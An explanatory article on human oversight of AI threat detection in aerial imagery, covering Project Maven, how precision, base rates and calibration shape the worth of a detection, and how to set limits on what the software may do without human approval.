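# Human control of AI threat detection in aerial imagery

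## How AI finds possible threats in aerial imagery, and what analysts do

AI threat detection in aerial imagery uses computer-vision software to search pictures from drones, aircraft and satellites for possible threats, such as missile launchers, armoured vehicles or armed people. Its main users are armed forces and intelligence agencies. The software marks places in an image, and people then work out what each one shows and whether anyone should act on it. Human control here means the rules and working habits that determine what the software may do by itself and what a person must check before anyone acts.

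Civilian agencies run the same kind of search. Border services look for people and vehicles in remote areas, and fire services look for smoke and heat in images from lookout cameras, aircraft and satellites. Their mistakes are usually less serious. For example, a fire crew might lose an afternoon driving out to a farmer burning stubble. Most of the public record, however, concerns the American military, particularly its Project Maven programme.

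### The images and what a detector returns

Drone video can follow one car or watch one courtyard for hours, but it covers little ground. Satellites photograph far wider areas, one moment at a time, and cloud or darkness can spoil the picture. Synthetic aperture radar works through cloud and in the dark. The satellite or aircraft sends out microwave pulses as it moves and builds an image from the echoes. The image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but its brightness shows how strongly a surface reflects the pulses back, so metal corners look very bright and smooth tarmac is nearly black. Analysts need training to read such images, and a detector trained on photographs generally does poorly on them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, uses both photographs and radar images. NGA (2025) lists 1.4 million images in its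 unclassified store, from suppliers that include Planet, which takes photographs, and ICEYE, which operates radar satellites.

A detector is a neural network trained on many images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. For each object it finds in a new image, it returns the coordinates of a box around the object, a class such as "truck" or "tank", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Together these form a detection, which marks a probable object of that class and is not yet a finding. The classes come from a fixed list. Maven's first list had 38, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. If a vehicle is not on the list, the detector either misses it or assigns it the closest class on the list.

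A score of 0.87 means an 87 per cent chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated for the conditions, so that about 87 in 100 detections with that score are correct in the same terrain, light and season. A detector calibrated over desert in summer may not be calibrated over forest under snow. Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a detection goes to an analyst. A lower threshold catches more of the real threats but also sends the analyst more false alarms. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who once directed analysis at NGA and wants much wider use of the technology, finds little doctrine for handling confidence scores or uncertainty in operations.

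Three measures describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of real threats that the system detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it marks as threats. Precision is the share of detections that are real threats, and it matters most to an analyst reviewing a detection. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all objects examined that are real threats, so a detector with high recall can still have very low precision.

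### One truck, from image to action

A drone might photograph a truck parked beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. Job titles vary between forces, but the work divides roughly as follows.

The first step is collection. The collection manager is responsible for it and decides which sensor to point at which place and when. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned software service that would continuously offer collection managers options for where to look next.

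The detector then returns its box, labelled "military truck", with a score of 0.87. Nobody has yet made a judgement about this particular truck. The engineers who trained the model, the office that accepted it for service, and whoever set the threshold are responsible for detection, and they made their choices earlier. NGA has announced a pilot scheme to accredit such models.

Since 0.87 clears the threshold, the truck reaches an imagery analyst, who is responsible for verification. This means checking, against the image and other evidence, what an object is, what people use it for and whether the information is current. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), analysts review the labels, and the software makes the review quick and straightforward. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned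 to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, relays one officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

That may have been automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, or the detections may have been good. The anecdote isn't enough to tell which. To find out, a supervisor would need to measure how well an analyst checks detections by placing seeded test images, which have known answers, in the analyst's queue unannounced. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

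Next, an all-source intelligence analyst or a targeting officer checks the truck against earlier images, intercepted communications, reports from people on the ground and lists of protected sites, and judges whether it is a military objective. An independent check helps most at this point, meaning one whose errors do not come from the same image, model, database or earlier verdict as the judgment it tests. A colleague who looks at the same frame with the same box already drawn on it adds little.

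A commander with the necessary authority decides whether to strike, keep watching or drop the matter, normally with a lawyer's advice. (The dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether software should ever make that decision.) Analysts remain responsible for their judgements after they pass on the file. Pierson points out that in American intelligence they are personally answerable for judgements that may influence military action. The crew or unit that carries out the order is responsible for the action itself, and for calling it off if the scene has changed, for example if a bus has pulled up beside the truck.

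These steps used to happen in separate places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had worked across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, one user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one interface. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that called the manual process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". But each handover also created a pause and gave another person a reason to look at the target. When one interface holds the whole sequence, someone has to put those pauses back deliberately. CSIS writes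 that the software speeds up targeting without loss of analytical rigour, but it offers measurements only of speed and staffing.

### Is something there, what is it, and is it a threat?

Labeling a truck a "threat" on screen combines three separate questions. The first is whether there is an object at that spot rather than a shadow or a pile of pallets, the second is what the object is, and the third is whether it endangers anyone. A detector trained on appearance learns what trucks look like from above, so it can be used to answer at most the first two.

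How precisely an object must be identified depends on the purpose. Pierson notes that general analysis often requires only knowing that something is a tank or a truck, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, with legal and escalation consequences if the identification is wrong. Labels this specific are hard to obtain and become outdated as an adversary modifies or disguises its equipment.

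Whether the truck is a threat depends mostly on things the image doesn't show, such as who is driving it, what is under the tarpaulin, whose side it is on and whether it has moved in a month. A detector can give the same box, class and score to two identical pickups, one carrying farm workers and the other a mortar team with its weapon covered. A few classes are less ambiguous. A mobile missile launcher, for example, has no civilian use, but it may still be a decoy, a wreck or an ally's. Fire services have the same problem when a detector correctly finds smoke and only the register of planned burns shows that the fire is no cause for concern.

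NGA would like detectors to learn behaviour as well as appearance, so that they can identify threats directly. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in a talk reported by ExecutiveGov (2025) that the next stage of Maven would include new models for equipment "or even behaviors that we want to prioritize". He conceded that a predicted threat would need some corroboration before anyone briefed a commander or the president on it. Corroboration is important because a model of behaviour learns which visible patterns people have labelled as threatening in the past, and a man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. Language models could also be used to infer threats. A former Maven technology chief at NGA told Manson, as CSIS recounts, that they can process thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret an adversary's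 intent. Neither account gives any figure for how often such interpretations are right.

### Why agencies automate the search

The case for automation rests on the volume of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from its satellites. Keeping up with that one company would take about 31,000 analysts (85 times 365). The estimate comes from a firm that sells imagery and covers all of its images, including those of open sea, so it is a poor guide to how many people an agency should hire. But it does show why agencies looked only where they expected to find something. According to CSIS, some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and no one reviewed the footage.

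Hiring was not going to close the gap between the amount of imagery and the analysts available to review it. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), covering a speech by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven at its start, calls adding 1,000 analysts "neither realistic nor feasible". Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project, hoped instead that software would let one analyst do two or three times as much work. NGA expects that its data could triple over five to ten years, which could cancel out that gain.

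All this supports using software to search the imagery, but it is a weaker argument for hurrying the people who check the results. Their workload grows with the number of detections, which Whitworth puts at millions a day in MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) (the text prints "detectors", evidently for "detections"). Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) quotes him on the Army's ambition for units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, choosing and dismissing targets. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has tried a targeting cell of twenty people in exercises. If a cell that size shared the decisions evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be plenty to dismiss a shadow, but it is far too little to establish who uses a warehouse unless most of the work was done beforehand.

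### Project Maven

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, started Maven with a memo on 26 April 2017. In the memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), he asked for "object detection, classification, and alerts" in drone video to support the campaign against Islamic State. That year, Cukor said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

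Kraus recounts that in the first deployment, in Somalia, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Its detections were wrong more often than right, so their decision was not algorithm aversion. They later used it again, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner. In 2020 the team began training models on satellite photographs, and the 18th Airborne Corps began testing the software for targeting. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the corps used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

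By then the name Maven covered two things. One is the set of image detectors, which NGA took over in January 2023 and calls NGA Maven. According to Defense Daily (2023), it became a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, that November. The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software, which displays the detectors' output on a map and combines it with other data. By Manson's count, it had 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because improving the detector can help if it mistakes a warehouse for a barracks, but not if a hospital is missing from the map, which is a fault in another data source.

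Sources still use the name "Maven" inconsistently. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) calls Project Maven "now-defunct", while NGA lists Maven among its active programmes and CSIS applies the name to the whole effort. It seems that the original Pentagon team no longer exists and that the detectors have continued under NGA.

The Maven Smart System has spread fast. A March 2026 memo gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office sole oversight of it and ordered that it become a programme of record by the end of September. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, a period that included the war in Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the whole Marine Corps, including reserves, gained access (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).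 NATO declared its own version technically complete as of June (NATO, 2026), and Poland signed a contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

Officials credit the system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, about 340 a day. That figure comes from people promoting the system, and it doesn't show how many of the targets analysts had identified correctly. The Pentagon inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is an outside assessment of the detectors' part of the work. The report is secret, and so is its one recommendation, which remains open.

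## What a detection is worth when real threats are rare

An analyst who opens a detection needs to know how likely it is to be a real threat. This probability is the detector's precision, which is easy to calculate from the base rate, the recall and the false-alarm rate.

### Working out precision

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 objects in a week of imagery from one region, mostly vehicles and small buildings, and 20 of them are real threats. The base rate is 1 in 5,000. The detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. (The numbers are invented for the example.)

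The detector finds 18 of the 20 threats. It also marks 1 per cent of the 99,980 harmless objects as threats, which adds about 1,000 false detections. The analyst therefore receives about 1,018 detections, of which 18 are real, so precision is about 1.8 per cent.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard method in probability theory for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

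precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all objects that are real threats and have a detection. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but have a detection. With the numbers above, 0.00018 ÷ (0.00018 + 0.009998) again gives about 1.8 per cent.

The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. Before the detection, the odds that an object is a threat are 1 to 4,999. A detection multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90. The new odds are 90 to 4,999, or about 1 to 56.

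The detector leaves the analyst about 1,000 objects to look at instead of 100,000, and nearly all the threats are among those 1,000. That makes it very useful for searching, but 98 of every 100 detections are wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all objects that the detector classifies correctly, does not show this. In the example it is 99 per cent, but a program that never marked anything would score 99.98 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the 20 threats. A buyer can learn almost nothing from an accuracy figure for a rare object without the recall and the false-alarm rate.

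### Testing the detector

Engineers measure recall and the false-alarm rate on images that people have labelled and the detector did not train on. They first need a rule for what counts as a match, for example that the detector's box must overlap the box a person drew by at least half and have the right class. Without the rule, a test report is hard to interpret, because a box labelled "truck" around a real tank could count as a hit or a miss.

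The choice of test images matters even more. If the engineers cut one satellite picture into tiles and use some for training and others for testing, the same car park appears in both, and the measured recall is too high. The test images should come from different places and dates than the training images, and include many harmless objects that resemble threats. Pierson writes that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones, and that a model for targeting needs validation across sensors, conditions and time. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent over empty desert might mark every irrigation pipe in a farming district as a threat.

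Real threats are scarce, so testers often add extra ones to the test set. This is fine as long as nobody assumes the detector will have the same precision in the field. On a test set of 1,000 threats and 1,000 harmless objects, the detector in the example would make 900 true detections and 10 false ones, a precision of 98.9 per cent. In the region, its precision is 1.8 per cent with the same recall and false-alarm rate, because threats are much rarer there.

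Small test sets also make recall uncertain. If a detector finds 18 of 20 threats, its measured recall is 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly lie between about 70 and 97 per cent. Testers often count false alarms per image or per square kilometre, because a detector scans a picture rather than a list of objects. This works just as well for forecasting precision. If a region produces about 1,000 false detections and 18 true ones a week, precision is about 1.8 per cent however anyone counts the harmless objects.

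### Choosing the threshold

Suppose raising the threshold lowers recall to 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent. The analyst then gets 14 true detections and about 100 false ones. Precision rises to about 12 per cent, but the detector misses six threats instead of two.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the roughly 904 detections between the two thresholds, of which four are real. At one minute each, an analyst would need 15 hours to review them, or nearly four hours for each extra threat. Four hours is a short time to spend finding a mobile missile launcher, but probably too long for a pickup with a machine gun. If an analyst has only two hours a week for this region and starts with the highest scores, the lower threshold adds little except a backlog, because the analyst will seldom reach the extra detections.

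The base rate usually affects precision more than the threshold does. The table gives the same detector's precision in places where threats are more or less common.

| Real threats among the objects examined | Precision at the lower threshold (recall 90%, false-alarm rate 1%) | Precision at the higher threshold (recall 70%, false-alarm rate 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 87.6% |
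| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 41.2% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.8% | 12.3% |

A good tip is valuable because it raises the base rate for a particular place. If intercepted radio traffic places a missile unit in one valley, a detection there is far more likely to be correct than an identical one 200 kilometres away. But nobody measures the base rate in a war, so someone has to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong. An analyst who already thinks of a district as hostile will estimate a high base rate, and ordinary detections there will then look convincing. Estimating the base rate from last month's detections is circular unless people verified them.

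### When a detection justifies action

Even 12 per cent may be plenty for some purposes and hopeless for others. A simple rule from decision theory separates them. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, B the benefit of acting on a real threat, and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting gains B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it gains pB − (1 − p)C. That is positive only if

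p > C ÷ (B + C)

B is the benefit compared with doing nothing, so it includes the harm that the threat would otherwise have caused. If C and B are equal, the bar is 50 per cent. If C is 50 times B, as it might be for a strike that could kill a family, the bar is 50 ÷ 51, or 98 per cent. If another pass by a drone costs a hundredth of what it would gain by confirming a real threat, the bar is about 1 per cent, and even the weak detections in the example clear it. (The next section sorts actions by the bar they need.)

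Neither threshold comes close to the 98 per cent bar. To reach it with a recall of 90 per cent, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 3.6 per million harmless objects, or roughly one false detection every three weeks in this region. Engineers would struggle to demonstrate a rate that low. When a test produces no false alarms, the usual rule of thumb is that the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of objects tested. They would therefore need to test about 830,000 harmless objects without a false alarm, all from the conditions in which the detector will work.

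To get from 1.8 per cent to 98 per cent, an analyst needs other evidence that is about 2,800 times more likely to appear if the threat is real than if it is not. At the higher threshold, the factor is about 360. A second look at the same picture is unlikely to provide evidence that strong, so the quality of the human check matters a great deal.

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but often the best choice is to wait an hour and look again, even when p is already above the bar. It also doesn't determine whether a strike would be lawful. And a high bar still permits many errors if a force acts often enough. If American forces had struck their 340 targets a day in Iran with exactly a 98 per cent chance of being right each time, they would have hit an average of about seven wrong targets a day.

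### Who decides what a mistake costs

C and B are judgements about harm, and testing a detector cannot determine them. In the American system, the people who can authorise force are responsible for these judgements. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, says that ensuring positive identification is the prerogative of the president, the secretary of defence and the commanders to whom they delegate it, while NGA sets standards for the models. In practice, whoever chooses the detection threshold also judges how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed threat, and that person may be an engineer who has never met the commander.

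A commander who orders strikes at 80 per cent is already treating C as no more than four times B, even if nobody has calculated the ratio. Commanders may be reluctant to write the ratio down, because it is unpleasant to sign a document saying that C = 50B, which means accepting one wrong strike for every 50 right ones. One can also object that a civilian's life shouldn't be weighed against a destroyed mortar at any ratio. Writing the ratio down at least lets a lawyer or a superior dispute it.

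The ratio depends on the place as well as the weapon. In Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), Manson points out that an algorithm that mistakes open water for a ship may only waste a weapon, whereas a mistake on land can kill people. The two kinds of error also harm different people. A unit under mortar fire will put B very high, and the farm workers in the other pickup have no say over C. This is a good reason to set the ratio before an operation and have someone outside the unit approve it.

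The same calculation should include missed threats, which are easy to neglect. False alarms annoy analysts all day, but a missed threat never appears in the queue, so analysts only ever press for a higher threshold. Agencies whose main job is warning are more concerned about misses. Whitworth told Defense One that the threats he or his analysts might miss keep him awake (*AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, 2025).

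An empty screen is also weak evidence that an area is clear when the detector misses many targets. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that a launcher is hidden in a valley, and the detector's recall for hidden launchers is 50 per cent. If the detector finds nothing, the chance falls only to one in nine. Such low recall is realistic where people hide their equipment. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". This is one developer's impression of his own front line, and he thinks the technology works better in large offensives, where equipment is in the open.

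### What a confidence score means

The truck in the previous section had a score of 0.87. That score can be used as p in the rule only if the detector is calibrated. To check, engineers group test detections by score and count how many in each group are correct. If 200 detections have scores close to 0.87 and 174 of them are correct, the scores in that range are calibrated. If only 50 are correct, a detection with a score of 0.87 has about a 25 per cent chance of being correct.

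Passing that check on a test set isn't enough, because a score's accuracy also depends on the base rate. Suppose half the trucks in the test set were military, but only 1 in 5,000 in the region is. On the test set, a score of 0.87 raised the odds from even to about 6.7 to 1. Multiplying the region's starting odds of 1 to 4,999 by the same factor gives about 1 to 750, so the chance that this truck is military is roughly 0.13 per cent. (The earlier factor of 90 was an average over all detections above the threshold, and a single score can raise the odds by much less.) Engineers can correct the scores if they know both base rates and if the trucks look alike in both places. Otherwise, the 0.87 on an analyst's screen is accurate only for the test set.

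Scores can be even less reliable when the images change. A Defense One article of December 2021, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, the engineers first had the program search for one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant from the side. They then switched to a sensor that viewed the scene from almost directly above, and had the program search for several missiles. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90 per cent confidence, which Simpson blamed on the training data.

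Many decisions would be reversed if the probability that a detection is real were 25 per cent rather than 90. Suppose acting on a false detection does five times as much harm as acting on a real one does good, so that acting is justified only if p is above 83 per cent. Acting would gain 0.4B on average at 90 per cent, but lose 3.5B at 25 per cent. A commander who applied the rule correctly but used 90 per cent when the true figure was 25 would order something very harmful and believe it was justified.

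Simpson gave his account orally, named no test report, and didn't say how many images the engineers used or whether "right" meant finding the missiles or labelling them correctly. His account is good evidence that a detector can be badly overconfident after a change of sensor and angle, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also concerns an experimental program from five years ago.

Recalibration can fix the scores. Engineers take labelled images from the new conditions, measure how often detections with each score are correct, and replace the old scores with those frequencies. That would change Simpson's 90 per cent to 25 per cent, which is more accurate, but the detector would not find any more missiles. Engineers have to retrain it to achieve that.

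### New terrain, weather, sensors and camouflage

A detector learns patterns of brightness, colour and shape from the background as well as the object. If nearly all the tanks in its training images stand on pale sand with a sharp shadow beside them, the software learns to match the sand and the shadow too. Snow changes the contrast, and cloud hides part of the outline. A launcher has a recognisable profile from the side, but from above it is a long rectangle, much like a lorry. A new sensor changes the resolution and the noise even when the scene is identical. Camouflage is harder still, because the people who apply it try to break up the patterns a detector needs, and they change their methods when the old ones fail.

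Bloomberg reports that much of the US military's imagery came from the Middle East, and that the algorithms did much worse in Ukraine, with its snow, cloud and rain. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes models whose success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These figures are second-hand, and the review doesn't define success, so they are best taken as an illustration.

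Recall and the false-alarm rate can get worse at the same time. If a move to new terrain cut the recall in the main example from 90 to 60 per cent and tripled the false-alarm rate to 3 per cent, the analyst would receive 12 true detections and about 3,000 false ones. Precision would fall from 1.8 to 0.4 per cent, but the analyst couldn't tell from the screen, because the boxes would look the same and the threshold wouldn't have changed.

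The obvious remedy is training data from the new conditions, but such data is hard to get for military objects. Makers of driverless cars can send out a car to film more pedestrians, but nobody can do that with Russian or Chinese missile launchers. The 2021 article describes a partial substitute called synthetic data, which is artificial pictures or video that engineers generate from real ones. Adding synthetic snow to a picture of a real tank may help, but it doesn't show how the crew will hide the tank in winter. Pierson is more optimistic, and writes that recent foundation models, large general-purpose models that engineers adapt to particular tasks, already let detectors cope with new sensors and environments using less hand-labelled data. That is plausible, but she supports it with an essay by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and a Pentagon strategy document, and neither is a test of a military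 detector.

Retraining has also become much faster. NGA's GAMBLER system lets troops build detection models in the field from their own drone images, and Whitworth says that training one takes hours or days instead of months. This could help a great deal with unfamiliar terrain, but it also means that a unit may rely on a model that is only days old. Every retrained model needs its own test, because the earlier recall and false-alarm rate were measured on the old model. Measuring a false-alarm rate takes many labelled images of harmless things, which a unit in a hurry is unlikely to collect.

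### The published figures for Maven

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from early 2024. Bloomberg reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, and Maven closer to 60 per cent. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's figure could drop as low as 30 per cent when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the software searched for a new type of object. Military Times later attributed the numbers to Pentagon data but described them more broadly, as Maven's accuracy "overall" and "below 30%" in adverse conditions. Bloomberg's narrower version, about tanks, is safer to use.

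Neither account includes a false-alarm rate, so there is no way to tell how far an analyst should have trusted a detection. If 60 per cent was Maven's recall, the precision in the main example would be 1.2 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 10.7 per cent with a rate of 0.1 per cent. The soldiers were right about 84 per cent of tanks, so human verdicts aren't a perfect standard for measuring the software.

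Kraus describes the early detections in Somalia as wrong more than half the time, which means a precision below 50 per cent. That is poor, even if it is well above the 1.8 per cent in the example, because the software was marking people and vehicles, which are common in drone video. With so high a base rate, even a mediocre detector should be right most of the time.

All of these figures are old. Engineers improved the Maven Smart System in more than 50 rounds during its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, according to Bloomberg, and the detectors have had years of further training since. NGA now says Maven has helped commands with objectives that include improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It is unclear from this wording whether the models have reached that level or are still approaching it. NGA gives no figure, names no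 test, and doesn't say which humans, objects or weather the comparison covers. Pierson also writes of models that outperform people at detection, but gives no number.

When officials do give numbers, they tend to be about speed. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that everyone wants a report card and that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then gave a figure for latency, the time the models take to process an image, which had improved by 80 per cent in a year. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked. Faster processing and delivery do not change the precision of a detection.

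NGA's accreditation scheme comes closer to what an analyst needs. According to NGA (2024), it evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's model development and test procedures. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of which was in use in NGA Maven. Accreditation is a reason to think that someone competent examined how the developers tested the model, but an analyst can't learn from it the model's false-alarm rate over a particular province in February.

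The agency has also published a numerical target for mapping software. In March 2026 it asked companies for software to extract buildings, roads, runways and similar features with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and a goal of 99 per cent for some features, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026). These figures are requirements, not results, and they suit common objects much better than rare ones. An accuracy of 99 per cent is impressive in a town full of buildings, but in the main example, where real threats are rare, it goes with a precision of 1.8 per cent.

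Evidence about the results of strikes could in principle fill some of the gap. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there is no evidence that it made targeting more accurate. These findings weaken officials' promises of fewer civilian deaths, but they don't show how good the detector was. Deaths can rise because commanders order more strikes or accept more risk, even if every detection is correct. To separate these causes, an investigator would need to know, for each strike, what the detector marked, how the analyst interpreted it and what was actually there.

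## Setting the limits of what the system may do on its own

A detector that is wrong 98 times in 100 can usefully search a whole province, but nobody should let it start a strike. Several smaller tasks fall between searching and striking, such as sending a drone for a second look or putting a truck on a list. Someone has to decide beforehand which of these the software may do without human approval. Naming each task separately helps, because a "human in the loop" could be doing almost any of them.

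### Degrees of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the usual starting point. It divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A drone unit might automate the gathering and most of the analysis, leave the decision to people, and automate the action, since a guided missile steers itself.

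Sheridan had earlier helped devise a ten-step scale for decisions and actions. At the lowest step, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out if a person approves. One step higher, it proceeds unless a person vetoes the option within a set time. Higher still, it acts first and informs people afterwards, and at the top it ignores them.

The change from requiring an officer's approval to allowing only a veto matters most, because it changes what happens when nobody answers. Suppose the software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer can review only 50. If each target needs approval, the other ten wait, but if each goes ahead unless the officer objects within ten minutes, those ten go ahead without review. Official wording can leave this difference unclear. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried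 by NDTV, quotes an American targeting doctrine of April 2026 on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That could mean that a person can veto an action, or is only notified afterwards.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who used to search images and now only checks the boxes the software draws has a different job and can make different mistakes. Whoever sets the level of automation therefore has to consider what the analyst will still be able to do when the software goes wrong.

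### A table of permissions

Four questions help set the limit for each job: whether people can undo it, whom an error would harm, how much time there is, and who may approve or stop it. The answers below would suit the detector in the main example.

| Job | Can people undo it? | Whom an error harms | Time available | May the software do it alone? Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search images | Yes, they can search again | Anyone whom a missed threat later harms | Minutes to days | Yes. The office running the detector can switch it off |
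| Label an object | Yes, until the label spreads to other databases | People near the object, if others treat the label as a finding | Minutes to hours | Yes, if the label says "unverified". Any analyst can reject it |
| Rank detections | Yes, if someone looks further down the list | Anyone whom a low-ranked threat later harms | Minutes to hours | Yes. The supervisor can change the order |
| Point another sensor | Partly; the lost viewing time is gone | Troops who needed the sensor elsewhere | Seconds to minutes | Only with spare sensor time. The collection manager approves anything more |
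| Alert an analyst | Yes | The analyst, who loses time | Seconds to minutes | Yes, up to a quota. The supervisor can raise or lower it |
| Issue a report | Partly; a correction may not reach every reader | Anyone whom a reader's decision affects | Hours | No. A named analyst signs it and can withdraw it |
| Nominate a target | Yes, until the strike, if someone clears every list | People at or near the place | Minutes to days | No. A targeting officer approves it; any analyst or lawyer who doubts it can suspend it |
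| Start a strike | No | People at or near the place, including friendly forces | Minutes to days | No. A commander approves it; the commander or crew can call it off |
| Intercept an incoming missile | No | Crews of friendly or civilian aircraft | Seconds to a few minutes | Only in an area and period that a commander has set. The crew can stop it |
| Send a fire engine to smoke | Yes, the engine can turn back | Residents elsewhere who need the engine | Minutes | Yes, one engine on days of high fire danger. The duty officer can recall it |

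The fire service can let the system do more on its own than the army can, because false alarms about fires do less harm. Even so, a fire chief might withdraw the permission in the weeks when farmers burn stubble, since most smoke is harmless then. A person should still give any order to evacuate a village, because people can die on the roads during an unnecessary evacuation.

Even a ranking can determine which detections nobody sees. An analyst who has two hours a week for the region and spends one minute on each detection can review about 120 of the 1,018. If the software ranked a disguised launcher 400th, the analyst would not see it, just as if the software had missed it. A supervisor can reduce this risk by having the analyst spend 12 of the 120 minutes on detections drawn at random from the rest of the list.

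The software needs a quota as well as a threshold for pointing another sensor at a detection. A single second look uses so few resources that the rule for acting can justify one even for a weak detection. But if a drone spent ten minutes over each of the 1,018 detections, the job would take about 170 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Checking the roughly 114 detections at the higher threshold would take 19 hours. The software also shouldn't be able to take a drone away from soldiers who are relying on it.

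Several small permissions can also add up to a large one. Suppose the software labels the truck from the first section, ranks it near the top, sends a drone, runs the same detector on the new picture and raises the score because the two results agree. It had permission for each step, yet the truck now reaches the targeting officer with what looks like two confirmations, and no person has looked at it. Whatever fooled the detector the first time may well fool it again, so the second detection is not an independent check. Under the April doctrine, AI would compare data from several platforms to corroborate it, but that would help only where the platforms' errors have different causes. A force should therefore limit how many steps the software can take in a row before a person looks.

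### Writing a limit that people can apply

A usable limit for the truck might allow version 4 of the detector to send detections of military trucks that score above the lower threshold to the analysts' queue, in the northern district only and until 30 June. The detector could also request ten minutes of spare drone time per truck, for up to 20 trucks a day. It would not be allowed to add anything to a target list, and if nobody answered a request, it would do nothing. The permission would lapse if snow fell, the sensor changed or engineers retrained the model, and the duty supervisor could suspend it at any time.

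A supervisor can check each of these conditions, unlike an instruction to "maintain appropriate oversight", which two supervisors could follow in opposite ways while both claiming to have obeyed. The expiry date also matters because without it nobody has a reason to review the permission, so a permission granted for a quiet desert in summer tends to stay in force over a crowded town in winter.

The conditions should also cover failures. If the map service goes down, the detector can keep finding trucks, but nobody can see which buildings are hospitals. The sensible default is to let the system keep searching but stop it from nominating targets until the map service is restored.

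### The legal duty to verify a target

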